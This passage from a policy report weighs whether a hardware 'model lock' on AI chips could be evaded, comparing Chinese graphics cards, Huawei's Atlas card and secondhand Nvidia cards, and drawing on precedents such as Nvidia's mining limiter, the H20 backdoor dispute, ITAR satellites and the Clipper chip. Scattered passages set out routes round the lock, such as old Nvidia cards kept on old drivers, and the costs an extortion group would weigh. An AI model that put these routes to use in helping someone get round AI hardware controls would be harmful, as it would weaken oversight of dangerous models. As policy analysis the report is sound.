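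The Lisuan LX 7G100 has 6,144 arithmetic units running at 2 GHz, and each can do two operations per cycle, for a theoretical peak of 24.6 trillion operations per second. Its gaming performance is much lower than that peak suggests, at about a third of the RTX 5060's, according to TweakTown's *China's Lisuan LX 7G100 packs 24.6 TFLOPS* (2026). Much of the shortfall probably comes from drivers and other parts of the design that leave the arithmetic units idle.

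Reports on the drivers conflict too. Microsoft certified Lisuan's Windows driver in April 2026, which the repair website iFixit describes as a first for a Chinese GPU company, and Lisuan released three updates in four months. Notebookcheck's *Lisuan LX 7G100* reports that the card ran modern games without the severe driver problems of earlier Chinese GPUs, but Greenbaum describes stuttering and uneven frame rates. The harshest review is Andermahr's *Lisuan Extreme LX7G100 Founders Edition im Test*, published by the German site ComputerBase in September 2026. It calls the card "wirklich schlecht" (really bad) and titles one section "errors and problems without end".

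Game tests are an imperfect guide to how well a card will run a language model, because a driver must handle thousands of games that use the hardware in different ways, while most language models repeat a fairly small set of operations. Digital Citizen's *Lisuan's 7G100 gaming GPU launches in China* lists Vulkan 1.3 support for the card. Vulkan is a standard way for programs to use graphics chips from any maker. llama.cpp has a Vulkan version, so the card should in principle run common models without special code from Lisuan. Its speed and reliability would depend on the same drivers that gave the German reviewers trouble.

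Buyers outside China can get the card. ComputerBase got one from members of its community who had imported it, and the driver's installer was in Chinese. Neither problem would stop a determined hobbyist, but a buyer might have trouble returning a faulty card to a shop in China.

### Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo

Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo is an inference card for servers that hobbyists began importing in 2025 because it offers so much memory for the price. It has two Ascend 310P processors, which are much weaker than the Ascend chips in Huawei's large systems. The larger version has 96 GB of memory, 48 GB for each processor, and online sellers offered it for less than $2,000 that year. An RTX 5090, which has a third as much memory, cost $3,500 to $4,000 in June 2026.

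The memory is cheap partly because it is slow. Huawei used a type of memory found in phones and laptops, with a total bandwidth of 408 GB per second, or 204 for each processor, compared with about 1,800 for the RTX 5090. The Atlas also has no socket for a monitor and no fan, because Huawei expects a server to blow air through it. A home user has to add cooling, keep another graphics chip for the display, and find a motherboard and version of Linux that work with Huawei's driver.

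llama.cpp supports the card through Huawei's CANN software, though with fewer features than on Nvidia's cards. This makes the Atlas a plausible choice for a patient hobbyist with a large mixture-of-experts model. Take a model with 120 billion parameters that uses 5 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits it takes up 60 GB, too much for an RTX 5090, but the processors read only 2.5 GB per token. Even if the two took turns, with each handling half of the model's layers, the bandwidth would allow about 80 tokens per second. Actual speeds would be lower, but the owner of a single gaming card could not run the model from graphics memory at all.

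American rules might not deter this buyer. The 310P is far less powerful than the Ascend 910 chips that BIS named in its guidance, so the guidance may well not apply to it.

### Running the same model on each card

Qwen3.8-27B is a useful test because it is about the largest model a mainstream card can hold. The reviews of the Chinese gaming cards measure performance in games, not with language models, so the speeds below are estimates from memory bandwidth. The estimates use the same formula as the earlier comparison of data-center chips and assume that the model uses all 27 billion parameters for every token.

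At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 13.5 GB, which does not fit in the Lisuan's 12 GB. At 3 bits it takes up 10.1 GB and fits, but probably loses some accuracy. The Nvidia card in the table is the RTX 5060 Ti with 16 GB. In mid-2026 the cheapest one cost about the same as the Lisuan, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Maximum speed at 3 bits | Maximum speed at 4 bits |
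|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | about $485 | 44 tokens/s | 33 tokens/s |
| Lisuan LX 7G100 | 12 GB | 432 GB/s | about $485 | 43 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Moore Threads S80 | 16 GB | 448 GB/s | about $170 (2024) | 44 tokens/s | 33 tokens/s |
| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo | 2 × 48 GB | 2 × 204 GB/s | under $2,000 (2025) | 20–40 tokens/s | 15–30 tokens/s |

The lower figures for the Atlas assume that its processors take turns, and the higher figures assume that they share the work perfectly. The 4-bit version would be a tight fit on the 16 GB cards, because real files are often larger than this simple calculation suggests and the card also needs memory for the conversation.

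The Nvidia card and the Lisuan cost the same and have almost the same theoretical speed, but the Nvidia card can hold a better version of the model. The S80 looks like a bargain if anyone still sells it at the old price. In practice, both Chinese gaming cards would probably be slower than the table shows. Nvidia's software has had years of tuning, and well-tuned programs often get more than half of the theoretical maximum from its cards. If the Lisuan reached only a third of the speed its bandwidth allows, in line with its performance against the RTX 5060 in games, it would produce about 14 tokens per second, or 1.2 million tokens a day. That is still faster than most people read.

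Long prompts would be a bigger problem. A model of this size needs about 54 billion operations to read each token of a prompt, so the Lisuan, with its advertised 24.6 trillion operations per second, could read at most about 455 tokens a second. A 10,000-token document would take 22 seconds at that rate, and probably longer in practice unless the card can use a faster, lower-precision format. Nvidia's cards have separate circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers and would read it much faster. A person chatting with a model might not mind the wait, but an agent that kept rereading large files would spend much of its time reading them.

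Electricity adds little to the cost. The Lisuan draws up to 225 watts, so a full day of use takes at most 5.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a dollar in much of the world.

Under a lock, however, someone who wanted to run a forbidden model could not use a new RTX 5060 Ti, and would probably look for an older Nvidia card before a Chinese one. The RTX 3090, released in 2020, has 24 GB of memory and 936 GB per second of bandwidth. It could run the 4-bit model at up to 69 tokens per second, twice the limit of either 16 GB card, and it works with the software used in most tutorials. A lock introduced later would not affect it as long as the owner could keep using an old driver. As long as such cards are easy to find secondhand, Chinese gaming cards add little to what a home user can already do.

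### What would make these cards a real substitute

A Chinese card would become a serious alternative if it had much more memory than the old Nvidia cards, at a price ordinary buyers could afford. This is difficult because makers of AI servers have taken a growing share of the world's memory production, and the resulting shortage has raised the price of graphics cards, as Peddie explains in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026). Peddie expects that manufacturers may stop increasing the memory on their cards for a while, change their product ranges or raise prices.

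Chinese card makers face the same shortage, and as small customers they may get worse terms than Nvidia. Lisuan charges about $40 per gigabyte of memory on its card. At that rate, a 64 GB card would cost about $2,600, which is too much for a casual user but less than an RTX 5090. The shortage could also help Moore Threads. TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia's gaming cards are already hard to find. If Nvidia's mainstream models stay at 16 GB or less for several years, a 64 GB card would attract people who want to run larger models but have no interest in forbidden ones.

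Moore Threads and Lisuan would also need to make far more cards. To match even Intel's 2% of the market, a company would have to ship about 225,000 cards a quarter, more than seven times the batch Lisuan sold out. The US government put Moore Threads on a trade blacklist in 2023, which keeps it from using TSMC without a license. It therefore probably depends on Chinese foundries, where gaming chips compete for production capacity with AI chips that sell for much more.

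Lisuan's position is less clear because reports conflict about who makes its chip. iFixit and HardverFokusz.hu name TSMC, while DriversCloud's *Lisuan LX 7G100* names SMIC. TSMC seems more likely, since HardverFokusz.hu gives the process as N6, which is a TSMC process. If so, Lisuan may already be in trouble, because designers based in China lost the transistor-count exceptions in November. Its card could then still depend on the US government's permission, even though Воробьев describes it as independent of American patented technology.

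Limited production would protect Nvidia's market share better than it would keep the lock effective. Lisuan's first 30,000 cards would have been enough for all 20,000 would-be users of forbidden models in the earlier example, if those people had bought them. Even a mediocre card might be good enough for some of the harmful campaigns in *Small models, big threats*.

The software could improve faster than the supply of cards. A few engineers at Moore Threads or Lisuan, or a few volunteers, could make the most popular models run well long before the drivers could handle every new game. They would also need to publish an installer and instructions in English. Selling the cards abroad would take more effort, because most home users want a warranty and a local shop that takes back faulty cards.

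Lushan will be the first real test of whether a Chinese company can offer home users something they can't easily get elsewhere. If it has 64 GB of memory and about 900 GB per second of bandwidth, and sells for less than $2,000, it would be a better choice than a used RTX 3090 for many large models. It would appeal to far fewer people if it had the S80's bandwidth or cost as much as an RTX 5090. Lisuan's claims about the RTX 4060 are a good reason to wait for independent tests.

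## Whether buyers would move to unlocked hardware

Even a good unlocked card does little to weaken a lock if hardly anyone buys it. No lock on AI models is in force yet, so evidence of how buyers would respond has to come from comparable controls. Nvidia once limited what its own graphics cards could do, and Beijing has turned away American AI chips after accusing Nvidia of hiding backdoors in one of them. Older cases involve satellites, machine tools and encrypted telephones. In most of these cases several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell how much the restriction itself affected what buyers chose.

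### The buyer's choice

Let *V* be what the blocked use is worth to a buyer, and *T* what the same buyer would pay just to avoid having the lock, out of distrust of whoever controls it. Let *E* be the extra cost of doing the same work on an outside chip, including the price of the hardware, the electricity and the engineers' time. The buyer switches when

*V* + *T* > *E*.

A French bank with no wish to run a forbidden model, for example, would have a *V* of zero. If it needs the equivalent of a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s, the Nvidia chips would cost about $2.9 million, and moving its software to Huawei's chips would cost another $500,000 (an invented figure). If its work depends on memory bandwidth, 144 Ascend 950DTs would be enough, at about the same price as the Nvidia chips, so *E* is only the $500,000. The bank would switch if it distrusted the lock enough to pay about 17% more than the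 price of the Nvidia chips. If its work depends on arithmetic, it needs 486 Huawei chips at $9.7 million, and *E* rises to $7.3 million. To switch, it would have to be willing to pay an extra two and a half times the price of the Nvidia chips. Electricity and networking would raise both figures.

An extortion group that wants only to run a forbidden model has no use for a locked chip, so it would choose between buying chips from makers outside the licensing regime and buying nothing. The extra cost to the group is therefore the full price of those chips, rather than the difference between their price and that of locked chips. The 32 Ascend chips that can run Kimi K3 would cost about $640,000, and an engineer might cost another $100,000.

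| Buyer | Value of blocked use (*V*) | Extra cost (*E*) | Switches if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank whose work needs memory bandwidth | 0 | $0.5 million | avoiding the lock is worth over $0.5 million |
| Bank whose work needs arithmetic | 0 | $7.3 million | avoiding the lock is worth over $7.3 million |
| Extortion group | extra income from the model | $0.74 million | the model would earn over $0.74 million |

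The group should count only the income that the forbidden model adds. If it could extort nearly as much with an approved model, *V* would be small and buying unlocked hardware would make no sense. Someone who already owns an unlocked Nvidia card pays nothing extra, so even idle curiosity is enough reason to run the forbidden model.

Many buyers would move only partly to unlocked hardware. A university lab with one harmless model that the lock rejects could buy a single unlocked server for it and keep locked chips for everything else, so Nvidia would lose one sale instead of the whole account.

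Prices and speed tests give a rough idea of *E*, but *T* is much harder to measure. Purchases are better evidence of it than survey answers, because a manager who says in a survey that American chips are untrustworthy may still refuse to pay 17% more to avoid them.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The closest consumer precedent is a limit that Nvidia put on its gaming cards in 2021. At the time, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum paid people called miners to run the repetitive calculations that secured its records. Graphics cards did this well, so miners competed with gamers for them during a worldwide shortage. According to TechPowerUp, miners and resellers got roughly 700,000 new cards in the first quarter of 2021, about a quarter of the total.

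In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would have a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) presented this as a way to get cards to gamers and introduced a separate line of cards for professional miners. According to TechPowerUp, an Nvidia spokesman said the limiter was "not just a driver thing" and that a secure handshake between driver, chip and firmware kept owners from removing it.

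This design resembles the driver check that some people propose for AI models, but its task was easier because Ethereum mining always used the same algorithm. Even so, miners could switch to other currencies, some of which were more profitable on certain cards.

In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Its partners marked the boxes "Lite Hash Rate", and cards already sold kept their full speed, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The top-end RTX 3090 stayed unlimited. AMD declined to limit its cards, and one of its product managers said the company would not block mining or any other kind of work, PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining* reports.

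For several months, then, shoppers could choose between limited and unlimited versions of the same card. TechSpot (2021) collected eBay prices for new cards in August:

| Card | List price | With limiter | Without limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti | $400 | about $850 | at least $1,250 |
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | $700 | $1,400–1,500 | $1,800 or more |
| AMD RX 6700 XT | $480 | – | $793 |
| AMD RX 6600 XT | $380 | – | $633 |

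Miners had partly bypassed the limiter by that August, raising limited cards from 50% to 70% of their normal mining speed, and had fully bypassed it by May 2022, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*.

The $400 price gap between the limited and unlimited versions of the RTX 3060 Ti is a rare direct measure of *V*. The unlimited card gave miners 43% more speed for 47% more money, so they were paying almost exactly for the mining speed that Nvidia had restricted. The two versions performed identically in games, and TechSpot saw no reason for a gamer to pay the difference.

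AMD seems to have gained little from the limiter. Its two cards in the table sold for about 65% above list price, while even Nvidia cards with the limiter sold for at least twice their list price. Miners wanted an older AMD card, the RX 5700 XT, which cost $800 used, but they already valued it before the limiter existed. Most of the extra money people paid for unrestricted hardware apparently went to Nvidia cards without the limiter. This fits the expectation that users blocked by a model lock would look for older Nvidia cards before Chinese ones.

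Gamers showed no sign of leaving Nvidia. Retailers told TechSpot that cheap RTX 3060 Tis with the limiter sold out as soon as they arrived, while shops in Australia still had AMD's new RX 6600 XT ten days after its launch. Nvidia's continued dominance of desktop cards suggests that the limiter did the company no lasting harm. But gamers had a reason to welcome the limiter, since it was supposed to leave more cards for them at lower prices. A bank would get no such benefit from a lock on AI models. The limiter was also a private company's decision about a single use, so customers had little reason to worry about a foreign government.

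It is less clear how well the limiter deterred miners. NiceHash, a mining platform, said that it "did not discourage miners at all", according to PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. NiceHash had a commercial interest in saying so, but prices partly support the claim. A limited RTX 3060 Ti mined at 70% speed, so miners paid about $1,210 for the mining capacity of one unlimited card, slightly less than an unlimited card cost. The limiter had lowered the card's price enough that it was still worth buying for mining.

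Card prices don't settle the question, because they also depended on the shortage and on the value of Ethereum's currency. They had started to fall in mid-May 2021, before the newly limited cards reached the shops. But in the month before TechSpot's August survey, the currency rose by about 60% while card prices hardly moved, which may be partly because more of the new cards had the limiter. The experiment ended for an unrelated reason in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

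A chip with a model lock would not run a forbidden model at any speed, so no discount could make it attractive to someone who only wanted to run that model. Some buyers might therefore pay a larger premium for an unlocked chip than the $400 premium for a card that mined 43% faster.

### What Chinese buyers wanted and what Beijing ordered

China's response to Nvidia's chips is the most recent evidence that suspicion of hidden controls can reduce an American company's sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation.

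The summons came only weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. MERICS reports that around the same time, Beijing began systematically directing Chinese companies toward domestic chips and wanted Chinese suppliers to meet the demand for chips like the H20. Officials may have sincerely feared a backdoor, but the accusation also suited Beijing's industrial policy, which depended on finding customers for Huawei and Cambricon.

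China resisted the H200 more directly. In January 2026, just as Washington eased its licensing policy for the chip, Chinese customs agents were told to block it, according to the newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). American rules required the chips to stay in China, but Beijing had told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, so buyers could not satisfy both governments. In April the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Small batches arrived later in the year.

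Shanghai and several other cities also began to require state-owned data centers to get more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba placed large orders for Huawei's Ascend chips, which pushed prices up by about 20% in a few weeks, according to Jordamøn. These orders show that big companies would buy Huawei's chips when Nvidia's were hard to get, but not that they preferred Huawei's.

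Where Beijing had less control over the choice, Chinese companies kept using American hardware. Some bought smuggled Nvidia chips, and developers such as ByteDance and Alibaba rented large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). Developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024.

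Much of this evidence dates from before the H20 summons, and a shortage of Huawei chips explains part of it. But demand for Nvidia's chips continued afterward. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia was still the largest single supplier of AI chips in China, and smugglers were still bringing in its chips. Companies that feared an American backdoor more than they valued the chips' performance would not have paid middlemen for them.

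In terms of the buyer's choice, Beijing added a penalty for staying with Nvidia. If *G* is the cost of disobeying the government, a Chinese company switches when

*V* + *T* + *G* > *E*.

A customs block or a quota can make *G* so large that the buyer's own views hardly matter. *T* may have been small for many Chinese companies, given how hard some of them worked to get American chips.

Other governments could use a model lock to justify similar orders, but few have a domestic chip maker to promote. If Brazil or Indonesia banned locked chips, its companies would need another supplier, and Huawei cannot yet meet demand even in China. Nvidia also has less to lose in China than it once did, because Beijing had largely closed that market to it before anyone added a lock.

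Chinese companies would have a stronger reason of their own to avoid a model lock than they had to avoid the H20, because any refusal to certify Chinese models would raise *V* for every company that used them.

The H20 episode also weakens the claim that Nvidia can keep foreign trust simply by leaving controls out of its chips. Beijing accused the company of putting a backdoor in the H20, though nobody has publicly shown that there was one. A real lock would give such accusations more substance, and Nvidia could no longer flatly deny them.

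### Satellites sold as free of American rules

American satellite makers faced a rival that advertised a product free of US export controls. A 1998 US law put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. No device in the satellite enforced these rules, but buyers and manufacturers had to wait for licenses, and the rules also covered American parts inside foreign satellites. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, started marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite.

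The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* makes the case that the rules drove customers away. American companies had held an average of 83% of the market for commercial communications satellites before 1999 and fell to 50% afterward. Alcatel's share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. Some of the lost orders came from friendly countries:

- In 2003 Arabsat, an operator owned by Arab governments, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery.
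- Telesat Canada chose Astrium for its Anik F1R satellite because it was tired of the paperwork.
- Chinese operators bought at least six satellites from European and Israeli makers and none that were subject to American export rules.

The article puts the total loss to American manufacturers at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. That total includes several contracts they did not bid on because they expected trouble with the rules.

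Like the French bank, Arabsat and Telesat had no forbidden use in mind. They objected mainly to delay and paperwork rather than to American control itself. A certificate for AI models could drive away similar customers if approval took months, even if everyone trusted the authority that issued it.

But the shift did not last. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free*, uses a broader measure of satellite manufacturing and follows it for longer:

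| Period | American share of world market | Export rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | 63% | Commerce Department rules |
| 2002–2005 | 41% | ITAR |
| 2013 | 69% | ITAR |

American companies therefore regained their lead while the stricter rules were still in force. Hoffner blames much of the earlier decline on the collapse of the telecommunications boom, which bankrupted satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar. The industry also counts revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order, so some of the early fall reflects orders placed before the rules changed. The first "ITAR-free" satellite was not launched until April 2005, too late to explain most of the decline.

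The Space Review's article acknowledges the downturn and notes that governments partly own many satellite operators and may choose suppliers for political reasons. France also partly owned Alcatel.

A survey by the Air Force Research Laboratory gives a lower estimate of the damage. Companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems, or about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of its total revenue. Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to overstate their losses. The survey still suggests that export controls can substantially reduce foreign sales without threatening the whole industry, at least when the home market is as large as America's was.

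The State Department found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite, Thales's Spacebus 4000, contained American parts whose suppliers had failed to get export licenses. Regulators fined several of the suppliers, and Thales had given up the line by 2013. A chip designer that advertised chips without an American lock could have the same problem if it depended on TSMC or on Korean memory.

Chinese customers were the main market for these satellites, and US law barred or tightly restricted sales of American satellites to China. Their orders are therefore weak evidence of what buyers with a free choice would do.

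CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* describes foreign companies again trying to win customers with "ITAR-free" space products, helped by governments that want their own space industries. But in April 2026 Thales called American technology restrictions a risk but not a showstopper, and said it was still spending more than $100 million a year in the United States, according to Space Intel Report.

### Machine tools that stop working when moved

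Some Japanese machine tools contain a hardware lock. These computer-controlled machines cut metal parts, and a factory can use them to make missiles as well as cars. According to *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, a machine with the lock stops working if someone moves it or shakes it too hard, and owners should contact the supplier before moving or reselling it. DMG MORI, a large Japanese-German manufacturer, says it puts GPS-based relocation detectors in all its machines to keep them from reaching military users through unauthorized sales or bankruptcies.

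This lock also inconveniences honest owners, such as companies moving to a new factory. Yet DMG MORI (2024) said it was installing more of the devices, while admitting that it could not rule out illegal deliveries to Russia by third parties. It would probably be less willing to do this if the lock were driving away many customers, although government pressure may leave it little choice. Factory owners may also rarely think about the lock except when they move, whereas a lock on AI models could affect users whenever a new model came out.

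Russia turned to an outside supplier, China, for machine tools. China's share of Russia's foreign machine tools rose from 20% before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to 62% by the end of that year and 71% in 2024, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in the Odessa Journal. At first sight, buyers seem to have switched from locked machines to unlocked ones.

Sanctions explain the growth in China's share much better than locks do. Western and Japanese companies stopped selling to Russia after the invasion, so Russian factories would have needed new suppliers even if no machine had contained a lock. RBC-Ukraine reports that, according to Ukraine's military intelligence service, Russia bought more Chinese machines in 2024 because tighter sanctions had made Western ones harder to get. The growth in China's share shows how quickly a large buyer can change suppliers when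 it has to, but not how many buyers would leave because of a lock.

Russian factories seem to still prefer the older suppliers. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, about 80% of which had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion. Russian buyers also looked in China for secondhand machines by the Japanese maker Tsugami after the company left Russia in 2022. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* reports that one seller in Shenzhen offered models from 2001 and 2005. Buyers who look for 20-year-old Japanese machines when new Chinese ones are available must see a considerable advantage in them.

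Even the new Chinese machines often use German or Japanese electronic controllers, from companies such as Siemens and Fanuc, because Russian operators know these systems and have written most of their programs for them. CUDA ties AI developers to Nvidia in a similar way. StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling* argues that the controller makers are the only remaining point of leverage over the trade in these machines. But their control of a vital part has not stopped the trade so far, because Chinese manufacturers buy the controllers and resell them inside their own machines.

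Russian weapons plants kept running on a combination of old machines, new machines from an outside supplier, and foreign parts inside them. A group that wanted unlocked AI chips could likewise mix older Nvidia cards with Chinese ones, so it would not need any single supplier to replace Nvidia completely.

### The Clipper chip

CSIS presents the Clipper chip as a warning that American companies lose foreign sales when their products have built-in government controls. It says the plan caused a global backlash in which European and Asian companies sold alternatives by promoting their privacy, while American companies suffered commercial losses. Older sources support only part of that account.

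In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that encrypted telephone calls. Each chip contained a unique secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement known as key escrow. Police with a court order could get both halves and decrypt the calls. Clipper was closer to a backdoor than to a lock on use, because it did not stop its owner from doing anything.

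Private customers were free to ignore the Clipper chip. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that even federal agencies could choose other products. AT&T sold its secure telephone device in four versions, only two of which had the chip, and all four could make encrypted calls to one another. A buyer who disliked key escrow could get a very similar device from the same company. In the buyer's formula, *E* was close to zero, so even slight distrust was enough to make someone choose a version without the chip.

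By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 telephone security devices of all versions. The FBI had bought about 9,000 Clipper devices to get the market started. They cost over $1,000 each even in bulk, and most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Clipper's rivals had hardly any market to take, and the price and the lack of demand for secure telephones may have mattered as much as key escrow.

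The number of foreign encryption products grew. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 in 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group, paid for part of the study, and the count doesn't show how many products each company sold. A US government study found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets, but the National Security Agency, which helped write it, had an interest in the policy.

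The best example of a lost market involves a different restriction, American rules that let companies export only weak encryption. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, and it won half of the European market for internet banking software. Its customers had a practical need for strong encryption, so they would have had good reason to switch even if they had trusted the US government completely.

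Key escrow harmed the reputation of American products. A presidential advisory panel reported in 1998 that foreign governments and competitors often falsely told customers that all American encryption had a backdoor. The panel suspected that some were deliberately misreading US policy. A lock in Nvidia's data-center chips could similarly make buyers suspicious of American products that have no lock, including gaming cards and ordinary processors.

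The administration dropped key escrow in the late 1990s, probably mainly because it feared losing foreign customers. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including officials, lobbyists and privacy campaigners. Most thought industry's warnings about foreign sales had been very important, although a former technical director at the National Security Agency gave more weight to court rulings. The interviews took place more than 20 years later, and only about a fifth of the people approached took part.

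The warnings that key escrow would ruin exports succeeded without much testing. Stewart Baker, then the National Security Agency's general counsel, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim. Jim Dempsey, who campaigned on the other side, said the argument became "almost immovable", whether or not it was true. The argument gained strength in 1997, when the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse it.

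A model lock could fail in the same way, before many customers had bought outside chips, if Nvidia persuaded Congress that they were about to. Its warnings would deserve more scrutiny than Microsoft's got in the 1990s, because AI chips are much harder to copy than encryption software and foreign rivals have far fewer to sell.

Baker thought key escrow might have been commercially acceptable if each country had held the keys for products sold there, so that a Turkish customer would answer to a Turkish court. Nobody tried this arrangement. A similar one for AI chips would let each government decide which models could run on chips sold in its territory. That might reassure a foreign ministry or a bank, but a locked chip would be no different from an unlocked one in any country that approved every model.
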